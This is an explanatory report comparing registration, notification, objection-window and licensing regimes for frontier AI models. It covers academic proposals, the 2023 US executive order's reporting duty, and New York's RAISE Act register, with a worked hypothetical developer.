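# Registering frontier AI models and notifying governments of large training runs, as an alternative to licensing

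## What registration, notification, objection windows and licences each require

Registration and notification laws require AI developers to tell a government about the powerful models they train or release. Developers provide the information and carry on with their work. Licensing is stricter because developers must get permission before they start. An objection window, familiar from merger law, falls between the two. The company gives notice, waits for a fixed time and may then go ahead unless the government has objected.

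### Frontier models and training compute

The debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so which models count changes as better ones appear. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation models" for roughly the same thing, and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that these terms are not synonyms, but all are meant to distinguish the most advanced systems from the rest. One reason to treat such systems separately, according to the paper, is that developers cannot readily predict what a frontier model will be able to do before they build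 it, and may not know even afterwards. A company that fills in a government form before training can therefore describe its plans more accurately than the resulting model.

A legal duty also needs a line that a company can check for itself, and lawmakers have mostly drawn that line with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, over and over, as it works through a vast quantity of text and other data. Each adjustment takes many small multiplications and additions. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one such calculation on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP here counts a total, like kilometres driven. The similar-looking FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a speed.)

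The figure of 10^26 operations appears in several laws. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about four months. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of an international scientific review.

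*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out two reasons why compute suits lawmakers. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, but the link is loose because better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

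### Why governments depend on what developers disclose

Outsiders know Anthropic's figure only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said people outside the company had generally guessed too high, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report adds that the big laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. On the same day, the company also published a series of internal data on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

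Without a reporting law, a government has to estimate training compute from clues such as hardware and prices, and even careful estimates can be wrong. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate he had made from such clues. He had calculated that one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips' worth of compute. After Anthropic's disclosure, he thought 25,000 chips' worth was more likely.

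From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). No existing model had used that much compute when Convergence Analysis (2024) surveyed the rules, so officials learned nothing from the order about the models people were already using. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore only slightly overstates the problem when it says that governments must rely on what AI developers volunteer.

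Registration and notification exist to increase visibility, which is what a government knows about who is building which models, with what abilities and safeguards. Some developers now volunteer a good deal of information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. But a company that picks its own measurements can drop them later, and its competitors can pick different ones or none. A legal duty to report would give a government the same facts from every developer covered, on a known date.

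### What happens if the government does nothing

The four regimes differ in whether a developer that has filed everything the law requires may go ahead if no official ever replies.

**Registration** is a duty to file set information with a government. A complete filing is enough, and no approval is needed. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford study of proposals for AI law by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares it to ticking a box. The registrant supplies the facts, often pays a fee, and updates its entry at set intervals or when something material changes. If it fails to register, it faces a fine or another penalty. Company registration works this way. The founders name an agent who can accept legal papers, and from then on, as McKernon and colleagues explain, the company is visible and people can sue it. No official considers whether the business is a good idea.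 The database that holds the filings is called the register. Some authors call it a registry, but software teams also use "model registry" for the private catalogue in which they track versions of their own models.

**Notification** is a duty to tell a government about one event, such as a large training run or a release, before or shortly after it happens. The developer does not have to wait for a reply, just as a person who informs the vehicle office that they are selling a car can complete the sale without one. A register entry, unlike a notification, is a standing record that somebody has to keep up to date. Many laws require both.

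Under an **objection window**, the developer files and then waits for a fixed period in which the government may object. If the government doesn't object in that time, the developer may proceed. Large mergers in the United States follow this pattern. According to the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, the buyer and seller file their papers and normally wait 30 days. The agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or demand more documents, which extends the wait, usually until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. Once the time runs out, the companies may close their deal without any formal notice of clearance, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) notes, but they risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day if they close early.

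Under a **licence**, the developer may not go ahead until the government grants permission. A licence authorises something the law otherwise prohibits, so the prohibition stands while an application is unanswered. A medical graduate still waiting for a licence, for example, cannot start seeing patients. Guha and colleagues add that officials typically review applications substantially before granting a licence, and that applicants for occupational licences often have to meet education, training and examination requirements. For AI, the usual comparison is with the approval of new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the developer must run a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on them.

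| Regime | If the government does nothing after the filing | Who bears the burden of proof | When the government can first act | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer proceeds | The government, under some other law, if it wants to stop the developer | Once the filing arrives, with whatever powers other laws provide | Registering a company |
| Notification | The developer proceeds | The government, under some other law, if it wants to stop the developer | Once the notice arrives, before or shortly after the event | Telling the vehicle office about the sale of a car |
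| Objection window | The developer waits, then proceeds when the period ends | The government, which must show grounds for its objection | During the waiting period, before the event | Giving notice of a large merger |
| Licence | The developer may not proceed | The developer, which must show that it meets the standard | Before the activity starts; the prohibition holds without any action | Getting a licence to practise medicine |

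### One developer under each regime

A hypothetical company, Northlake, plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training will run from March to the end of June, and Northlake wants to release the model on 1 September. The law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the office in charge has too few staff to read its mail.

If the law requires registration before release, Northlake can file on 20 August, giving its name and a contact, the training compute, its test results and an outline of its security. It can then lawfully release the model on 1 September, even if nobody has read the filing. If the law instead requires notification of large training runs, Northlake can send its notice in February and lawfully start training in March, even if nobody has read the notice.

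Under a law with a 30-day objection window before release, Northlake must file by 1 August to release its model on 1 September. If nobody objects, it may release the model on that date, but releasing it on 25 August would break the law even if nobody ever would have objected. Under a licensing law, Northlake applies in July, as soon as it has test results to submit, and must wait for approval. If it has no answer by September, or even October, it still cannot release the model. Some licensing laws give officials a deadline, but a missed deadline helps Northlake only if the statute treats it as consent, in which case the statute has created an objection window, whatever its title.

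Now suppose a diligent official reads every filing, and Northlake's tests suggest the model might be of real help to people breaking into computer networks. Under registration, she can call Northlake, warn the agencies that defend those networks and look for a power to act in some other law, but the registration law itself gives her no power to hold back the release. Under notification of training runs, she hears about the model six months earlier, in February, but she learns only the size of the run and who is behind it, because there is no model to test yet. A law meant to provide both early warning and test results has to require a further notice before release.

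Under the objection window or the licence, she can act on the release itself, and here the burden of proof matters most. Suppose nobody can show from the tests that the model is either dangerous or safe. Under an objection window modelled on merger review, the government has to prove the danger. To block a merger, the FTC needs a court order, and the ground, in the words of the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*, is that the deal would "substantially lessen competition". An official with ambiguous evidence would probably lose, and Northlake could release its model. Under a licence, Northlake has to prove that the model is safe, so with the same evidence it could not release the model. Such cases could be common because, as Guha and colleagues observe, researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk.

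Registration and licensing also treat later changes to a model differently. In November Northlake retrains part of its model to fix a fault. Under registration it amends its entry, while under a licence somebody must decide whether the altered model is still the one the government approved. Guha and colleagues count this among the special difficulties of licensing AI, because developers update their systems often and an update can change how a model behaves.

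A law that requires registration before release makes it unlawful to release an unregistered model, and it may also ban customers from using one. But Northlake can satisfy such a law on its own, at any time, by submitting a complete form, whereas a licence would have to be granted by the regulator.

### Labels in statutes

A statute's name for a regime is a poor guide to how the regime works. US law requires the "registration" of every pesticide before sale. *About Pesticide Registration*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the applicant must submit safety studies and show that the product will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The EPA then weighs risks and benefits, and may refuse. If it does nothing, the product stays off the market, which makes this a licence by the test of silence. The agency's own manual describes the EPA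 as granting the applicant "a license or 'registration'" to sell.

Proposals for AI can mix regimes in the same way. A 2023 framework from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have required companies to register the development of sophisticated general-purpose models and obtain a licence to deploy them. The test therefore has to be applied separately to each event a law covers, and it is worth applying again when the law changes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, and allows that they could later need approval for particular runs before starting them. The developer might send much the same document to the same office under both versions, but if nobody answered, it could start the run only under the notification version.

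A government can also gain a veto without a licensing statute. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this happened in the United States in June 2026, when the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, ending public access to them. It says the controls turned a framework the government called voluntary into de facto licensing, because developers now had reason to think they could not release a powerful model without official consent.

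## The academic proposals for a national register of AI models

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that anyone who built a model slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, should have to describe it in confidence to a national register. The description would cover the model's size, training methods and data, and the abilities its developer knew about. The company would keep the model itself and the data files. In the United States, a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first. They thought that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let it start before Congress passed a new one.

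Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, studies legal institutions and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the piece. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

Developers would have no other new duties for the time being. The Carnegie proposal justified this on the grounds that existing laws already prohibit many of the worst uses of these models, and that officials first had to find out who was building what. The draft of the EU's AI Act at that time went further, because it attached other requirements to registration and would have put details of each model in a public database. The Carnegie proposal favored confidential filings to protect trade secrets. But outside researchers cannot point out mistakes in filings they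 never see, so a confidential register depends heavily on the officials who read it.

The proposal also described registration as a way to expose bad actors. Companies that mean no harm would register, so a company that avoided such a light duty would deserve a closer look. This works only if the government can find out that an unregistered model exists. The proposal would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask for proof of registration, but this check would miss a developer that has no customers.

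*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) later linked the plan to the scholar James Scott's idea of "legibility", his term for what a state must know about its land and people before it can tax or govern them. Official land maps and legal surnames are early examples. On this view, the registration threshold marks the point where officials stop understanding what companies are building, whether or not the models above it are dangerous. Hadfield also wants the government to be able to halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, which a simple filing requirement would not allow.

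### The fuller design of 2024

The Carnegie commentary left most practical questions open. Hadfield took them up again in a 2024 report with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng. Cuéllar and O'Reilly also collaborated on the report, so its design is largely the same plan in more detail. McKernon and colleagues give the register four aims. Officials would use it to track what the most capable models can do and to identify the models that an existing rule covers. Lawmakers would get evidence for deciding whether they need new rules, and the civil servants running the register would learn enough about AI to advise the rest of government.

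That last aim is one reason the authors want a government agency to run the register itself. A contractor might work faster and more cheaply, but it would gain the expertise that the government lacks. Outsourcing can also create conflicts of interest, and the authors cite as examples the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

The academic proposals recommend a national register over a local or international one. New York City set up a register in 2019 for the algorithmic tools that its own agencies used, but a city would struggle to make the world's largest AI companies register. An international register would need many more parties to agree. Countries could instead ask for similar information in their national registers, so that a company operating in several countries would not have to start from scratch in each.

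Under the proposal, the form would be short and ask only for facts that serve one of the four aims, mostly facts the developer already has. Developers would report the safety tests they had run, but the law would not require any tests, because the proposal treats those available as too immature to mandate. It leaves out mandatory standards and licences for much the same reason. Those tools suit industries that understand which precautions reduce which risks, and in 2024 AI developers did not. If a government later wanted licences, it could pass a separate law that built on the register.

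Requiring developers to register a model early gives officials more time, but a developer cannot yet report what the model can do and may have to describe many experimental versions that it never releases. McKernon and colleagues therefore set the deadline just before public deployment, when far more people gain the chance to misuse the model. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if its details leak, and they would like governments eventually to receive information about models still in development. Under their initial design, a company that kept a powerful model for its own use would never have to register it.

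### Other ways for a government to learn about AI

Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments could learn a great deal by measuring AI themselves, without asking companies for private information. Officials would test products on the market, count research papers by field and country, and track scores on standard tests, generally with no more access than an ordinary customer. One precedent was a 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance varied across demographic groups. Regular measurement could also give early warning. If research on AI for cyberattacks suddenly grew, for example, a government could spend more on defence.

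This plan relies on companies and researchers publishing their work, and by 2023 the leading companies were publishing less. OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its training compute or the details of its design. That year, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Each report would give the compute, the chips and their location, and the results of the company's own tests. Companies would send the first report ideally at least a month before training, then fuller versions as work went on, including one at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical specialists could run the programme.

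Shortly after three leading companies promised the UK government early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access could not replace reports. They said officials could not repeat some of the companies' tests or learn certain facts just by using a model, and would get access only after training had ended.

The proposals differ on when, if ever, Northlake, the hypothetical company that trains a model from March to June and releases it on 1 September, would report to the government. Mulani and Whittlestone would ideally have it file its first report by 1 February, while McKernon and colleagues would let it wait until 31 August. Under Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan, Northlake would file nothing, and officials would try out the model in September with the same access as any other customer.

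In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed registration as part of a larger system that included safety standards and ways to make companies follow them, from voluntary certification and fines to licences for releasing or even developing a model. They thought governments could start on standards and reporting immediately, but should reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where milder rules looked inadequate. They did not settle what a register entry should contain or when a company should file it, but they suggested audits and whistleblower protection, which could both give a regulator information that a company had left out of its filing.

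Other developers may need safety information as well. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only governments should see how a company trains its models, but that governments, competitors and independent experts should all see test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards. If criminals used a model to break into a network, rival companies would learn how the misuse happened but nothing about the model's architecture. A company would receive these reports only if it contributed its own, which gives it a reason to take part even in a voluntary scheme. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of information can overlap, since a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable. It leaves open how long before a release a company should report.

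The same people wrote much of this literature. Hadfield contributed to the Carnegie commentary, the 2024 design and the papers led by Anderljung and Kolt. Whittlestone contributed to the 2021 and 2023 monitoring plans and to Anderljung's paper, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to that paper, not every author endorsed every claim, which may be why Hadfield could sign it and still propose a register without licences. Because the proposals share authors, their agreement that governments need more information is weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be. The arguments for the proposals also rely largely on analogies with other industries, although Mulani and Whittlestone interviewed researchers, UK officials and company staff about theirs.

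### Proposals published in 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals tend to ask for more than a description of a model. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in 2024 and posted it in 2025. It starts from four duties that he saw emerging in existing rules: to give notice of frontier training runs, to describe security, to report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and to share safety test results. He proposed ways to strengthen each, such as giving auditors continuous, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. A large computing job that matched no notice could then reveal a developer that had filed nothing, which would help with the problem that the Carnegie plan left open.

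*The Closing Window* (2026) also recommends compulsory reporting of hardware stockpiles, along with AI capabilities and incidents. Governments would use the reports to decide when to restrain AI development, which is a more ambitious purpose than the Carnegie register's. The paper acknowledges that current tests often miss important abilities. This is a problem for the proposal and for any register that collects test results.

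Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A register built on that principle would have one entry for each company, and officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Officials would learn less about any single model, though, unless the registration form required details about each one.

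Proposals for international agreements are usually stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify compute thresholds. All four go beyond registration. They would prohibit training above some level, and three would also require licensing or monitoring at a lower one.

Several recent designs would register AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a person or company. Hadfield proposes a register of agents alongside her register of models. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes extending the state registries that already record American companies to cover agents, so that the public could connect an agent's actions to known people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by the scholar Werbach, in which a basic entry gives an agent a unique identifier. A fuller entry records what the agent does and which company is responsible for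 it, and gives that company legal protections as a reward for registering. Such registers would help courts work out who must answer for an agent's mistakes, but governments would learn little from them about the next frontier model.

| Proposal | What developers file | When | With whom | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | Usually nothing; officials collect public data and test products | Continuously | Government measurement teams | Yes, if officials publish rankings |
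| Hadfield and colleagues | Size, training methods, data and known abilities | Before deployment | A secure office in an existing department | No |
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Compute and test results, voluntarily | Before and during training; before and after release | The UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Information on development, models and uses | Left open | A regulator | Left open, with protection for sensitive details |
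| Kolt and colleagues | Training plans, test results, incidents and safeguards | Left open | Government; other developers and experts see part | No |
| McKernon and colleagues | Facts about the developer, model, security and tests | Before public deployment, with later updates | A national agency | Only whether a model is registered |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Notice of training runs, security, data centres and test results | From before training until release | The national government | Left open |

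### What governments adopted

A duty to report large training runs was the first of these ideas to enter US law. President Biden imposed it by executive order, without a new statute, three months after the Carnegie commentary had suggested this was possible. Rahman notes that companies also had to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. Because the order covered models still in training, it resembled the proposed training run reports more than the Carnegie register. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in February 2026 Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI.

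According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU now requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents and to assess and reduce risks. The EU's register of high-risk systems covers systems based on how they are used, for instance in schools or policing, and McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory.

The UK took up the idea of building expertise inside government. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, which gives it more access than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. But no law requires companies to send the training run reports of the 2023 pilot. China created its register, originally for algorithms, in 2021, before the Carnegie proposal. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the register has since grown to include frontier models.

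No government appears to have adopted the whole Carnegie design, in which business customers must check a confidential register of frontier models before they buy. The rule that companies must share safety reports to receive them does not seem to have become law anywhere. Continuous reporting by data centres also remains a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

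## Reporting and registration duties in the United States

The United States has had one federal reporting duty for frontier models, which lasted less than fifteen months. It covered much of what academics have proposed, including training plans and test results, but the public never found out what companies reported. The country's first state register of frontier developers, in New York, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require far less information. It will show who the largest developers are, who owns them and whom to telephone, but the statute does not require developers to mention any models in their filings.

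### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. Anyone who bought, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

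The order defined these models partly by their capabilities, such as performing well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security. A company can't test these capabilities before it trains the model, so the order added numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote better ones. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

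A cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. With the hardware of the time, meeting the speed threshold took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if the owner counted operations on 16-bit numbers, or about half as many if the owner counted operations on 8-bit numbers, which the same chip handles twice as fast. The order did not specify which to count, so two companies with identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

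### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

An executive order alone cannot compel private companies to hand over information, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry towards the needs of national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The Act also limits what officials may publish from confidential answers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had long used this power to survey industries that supply the armed forces.

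This route was fast because it needed no vote in Congress, but it also gave opponents their main legal objection. Free-market groups and Republican politicians argued that Congress had written the Act to keep factories supplying the military, and that Biden was stretching it to regulate a consumer technology. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Commerce replied, in effect, that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable, secure and available. That argument is easier to make for questions about stolen weights than for a permanent duty to report every safety test. No court ruled on the dispute before the order ended.

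The legal basis was also temporary. Section 705 was one of the parts of the Act due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, so even a successor to Biden who supported the reporting requirement would have needed Congress's help to keep it in force.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, to make the reports quarterly. An American company would have had to tell the Bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any acquisition of a cluster above the limit, that was under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent the company questions about the subjects in the order and any other information about safety or national security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After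 reporting once, a company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to add.

Northlake, the hypothetical company that starts training on 1 March, would have had to file its first notice by 15 October of the previous year if it had already made its plans by then. It would have answered questions about security later that autumn. Officials would have known about the run more than four months before it began, earlier than under any of the academic proposals that set a date. The rule would not have let them stop the run, and Northlake could have started on time even if the Bureau had never sent it any questions.

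The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to be covered and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. That is around 330 hours per company, or about two months of one person's time, which is not much for a business that can afford such a training run.

The department asked for comments on the quarterly timetable, the storage of the answers and the thresholds, all of which raised real difficulties. Developers change their plans often, so a six-month forecast is partly guesswork, and lawyers are wary of guessing on a compulsory federal form. The answers would have brought together the training plans and security measures of every leading American developer, making them a target for foreign intelligence services. Because of the catch-all question, companies could not tell in advance how much they would have to disclose. A final rule could have fixed most of these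 problems, for example by accepting forecasts made in good faith and narrowing the questions, but it could not have resolved the dispute over whether the Defense Production Act allowed Commerce to issue the rule at all.

### What companies reported

The Commerce Department started asking AI developers for information before it had a reporting rule. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, described a survey that would require companies to disclose each new large model they trained, along with safety data. By September the department was calling that year's effort a pilot survey, which suggests it was smaller than the January announcement implied.

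Commerce did not publish the names of the companies it surveyed or their answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported a run above 10^26 operations. No finished model was publicly known to have passed that threshold while the order was in force. But the duty also covered planned training, and some runs that crossed the threshold were probably under way by the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public clues, placed Grok 3 above 10^26 operations, and Elon Musk's xAI released that model in February 2025, a month after the order ended. If the survey worked as Raimondo described it, officials should have heard about such runs while companies were still preparing them.

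President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy. Commerce never issued the final rule. The episode shows that a government can set up a reporting duty in three months if a suitable statute already exists, and that the next president can end it in a day. It offers almost no evidence on whether the information was useful, because nobody outside government has seen any of it.

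### New York's RAISE Act

New York imposed its duty by statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

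The amendment replaced the entire original text, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new version drops that ban. Its section 1428, given in full in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), instead forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in any part of New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the state's costs.

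Legislators thus replaced a rule about dangerous models with one about paperwork. A developer can lift the new ban itself by filing a statement and making the required payment. The section assigns no official to approve the statement, so by the test of silence it creates a registration duty, even though it is worded like a licensing law and might one day be used as one.

**Who must file.** A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later retraining. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. It must file, as a large frontier developer, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue would therefore not have to file, however powerful its model. The New York State Senate's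 text of the amending bill also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's universities shared computing power.

**What they file.** The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- the address of its head office and of each office in New York
- its owners
- a first, second and third contact for questions from government.

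A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more, presumably because securities law already makes its large shareholders public.

Every item in the statement concerns the company, so a developer would not have to give the number of its frontier models, or any model's name, training compute or test results. The new office that runs the register has some power to require more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting requirements by regulation. New York could therefore turn its register of companies into a register of models without new legislation, though a company might argue in court that the office cannot require anything beyond the list in section 1428.

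**Renewal and fees.** A statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or if any of the reported facts changes materially. The state divides the whole cost of running the Act among the large developers "in pro rata shares". The section sets no amount and gives no basis for calculating the shares. The basis matters a good deal because only a handful of companies will split the cost, and an equal split would fall hardest on the smallest of them.

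**Penalties.** The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid share. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The daily fine for closing a large merger too early is more than fifty times as high.

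The attorney general can sue for the larger amounts cited in news reports, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She can do so when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, and Pozza and colleagues read this as including the disclosure statement. If they are right, the first missed filing could cost $1 million, which is still small for these companies. The Act does not expressly authorize shutting down an unregistered developer's work. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a business's repeated illegal conduct under an older New York law, but nobody has yet tried that against an AI developer.

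The clause on daily fines is loosely drafted. The ban applies to large frontier developers, but this clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the Act never defines. The clause probably doesn't apply to a customer running a downloaded model, because it covers only disclosures "required by this section", and the section requires them only from large developers. New York has not adopted the ban on using unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, so customers need not check the register before they buy.

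### What New York officials will learn from other filings

Most of what the state learns about models will come from the Act's other requirements. Large developers must send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover some of the unreleased models that the design by McKernon and colleagues would not have covered. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. If people are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

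Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, with little beyond the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

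If Northlake earns enough to be covered and does some of the work in New York, it must have its statement on file when it starts training in March. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* also describes filing as a step before development. The statement need not mention the training run. If Northlake's staff were already using the model, state officials might first read about it in one of the company's quarterly summaries. Otherwise, they might first read about it in the transparency report on 1 September, at the same time as the public.

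The 10^26 threshold also excludes more models than legislators probably expected, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A company with even one model above the threshold has to register, but it doesn't have to give the state transparency or incident reports for models below it.

### Opening the register

The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect, to register. A little over seven weeks should be ample time to complete a form that covers names, addresses and owners.

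Reading the other filings will take more people. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On the day the portal opened, the governor also launched a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. A week later, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit to enforce the Act and said hiring was under way. A spokesperson declined to specify what the state would do to companies that failed to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

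DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will contain nothing new about the best-known companies, such as OpenAI. It should be more useful for identifying a company that has just crossed one of the thresholds, or a foreign one with a small office in Manhattan. The private contact details may be the most useful part of a filing, because an official who learns of an incident at night will know whom to call.

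A court could still strike down the Act, or Congress could override it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. A federal law overriding state rules could end New York's register as abruptly as Trump's earlier order ended the federal reports, but Congress would have to pass it.

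### California and Illinois

New York modeled much of its Act on California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that they require identical frameworks and transparency reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who work for developers.

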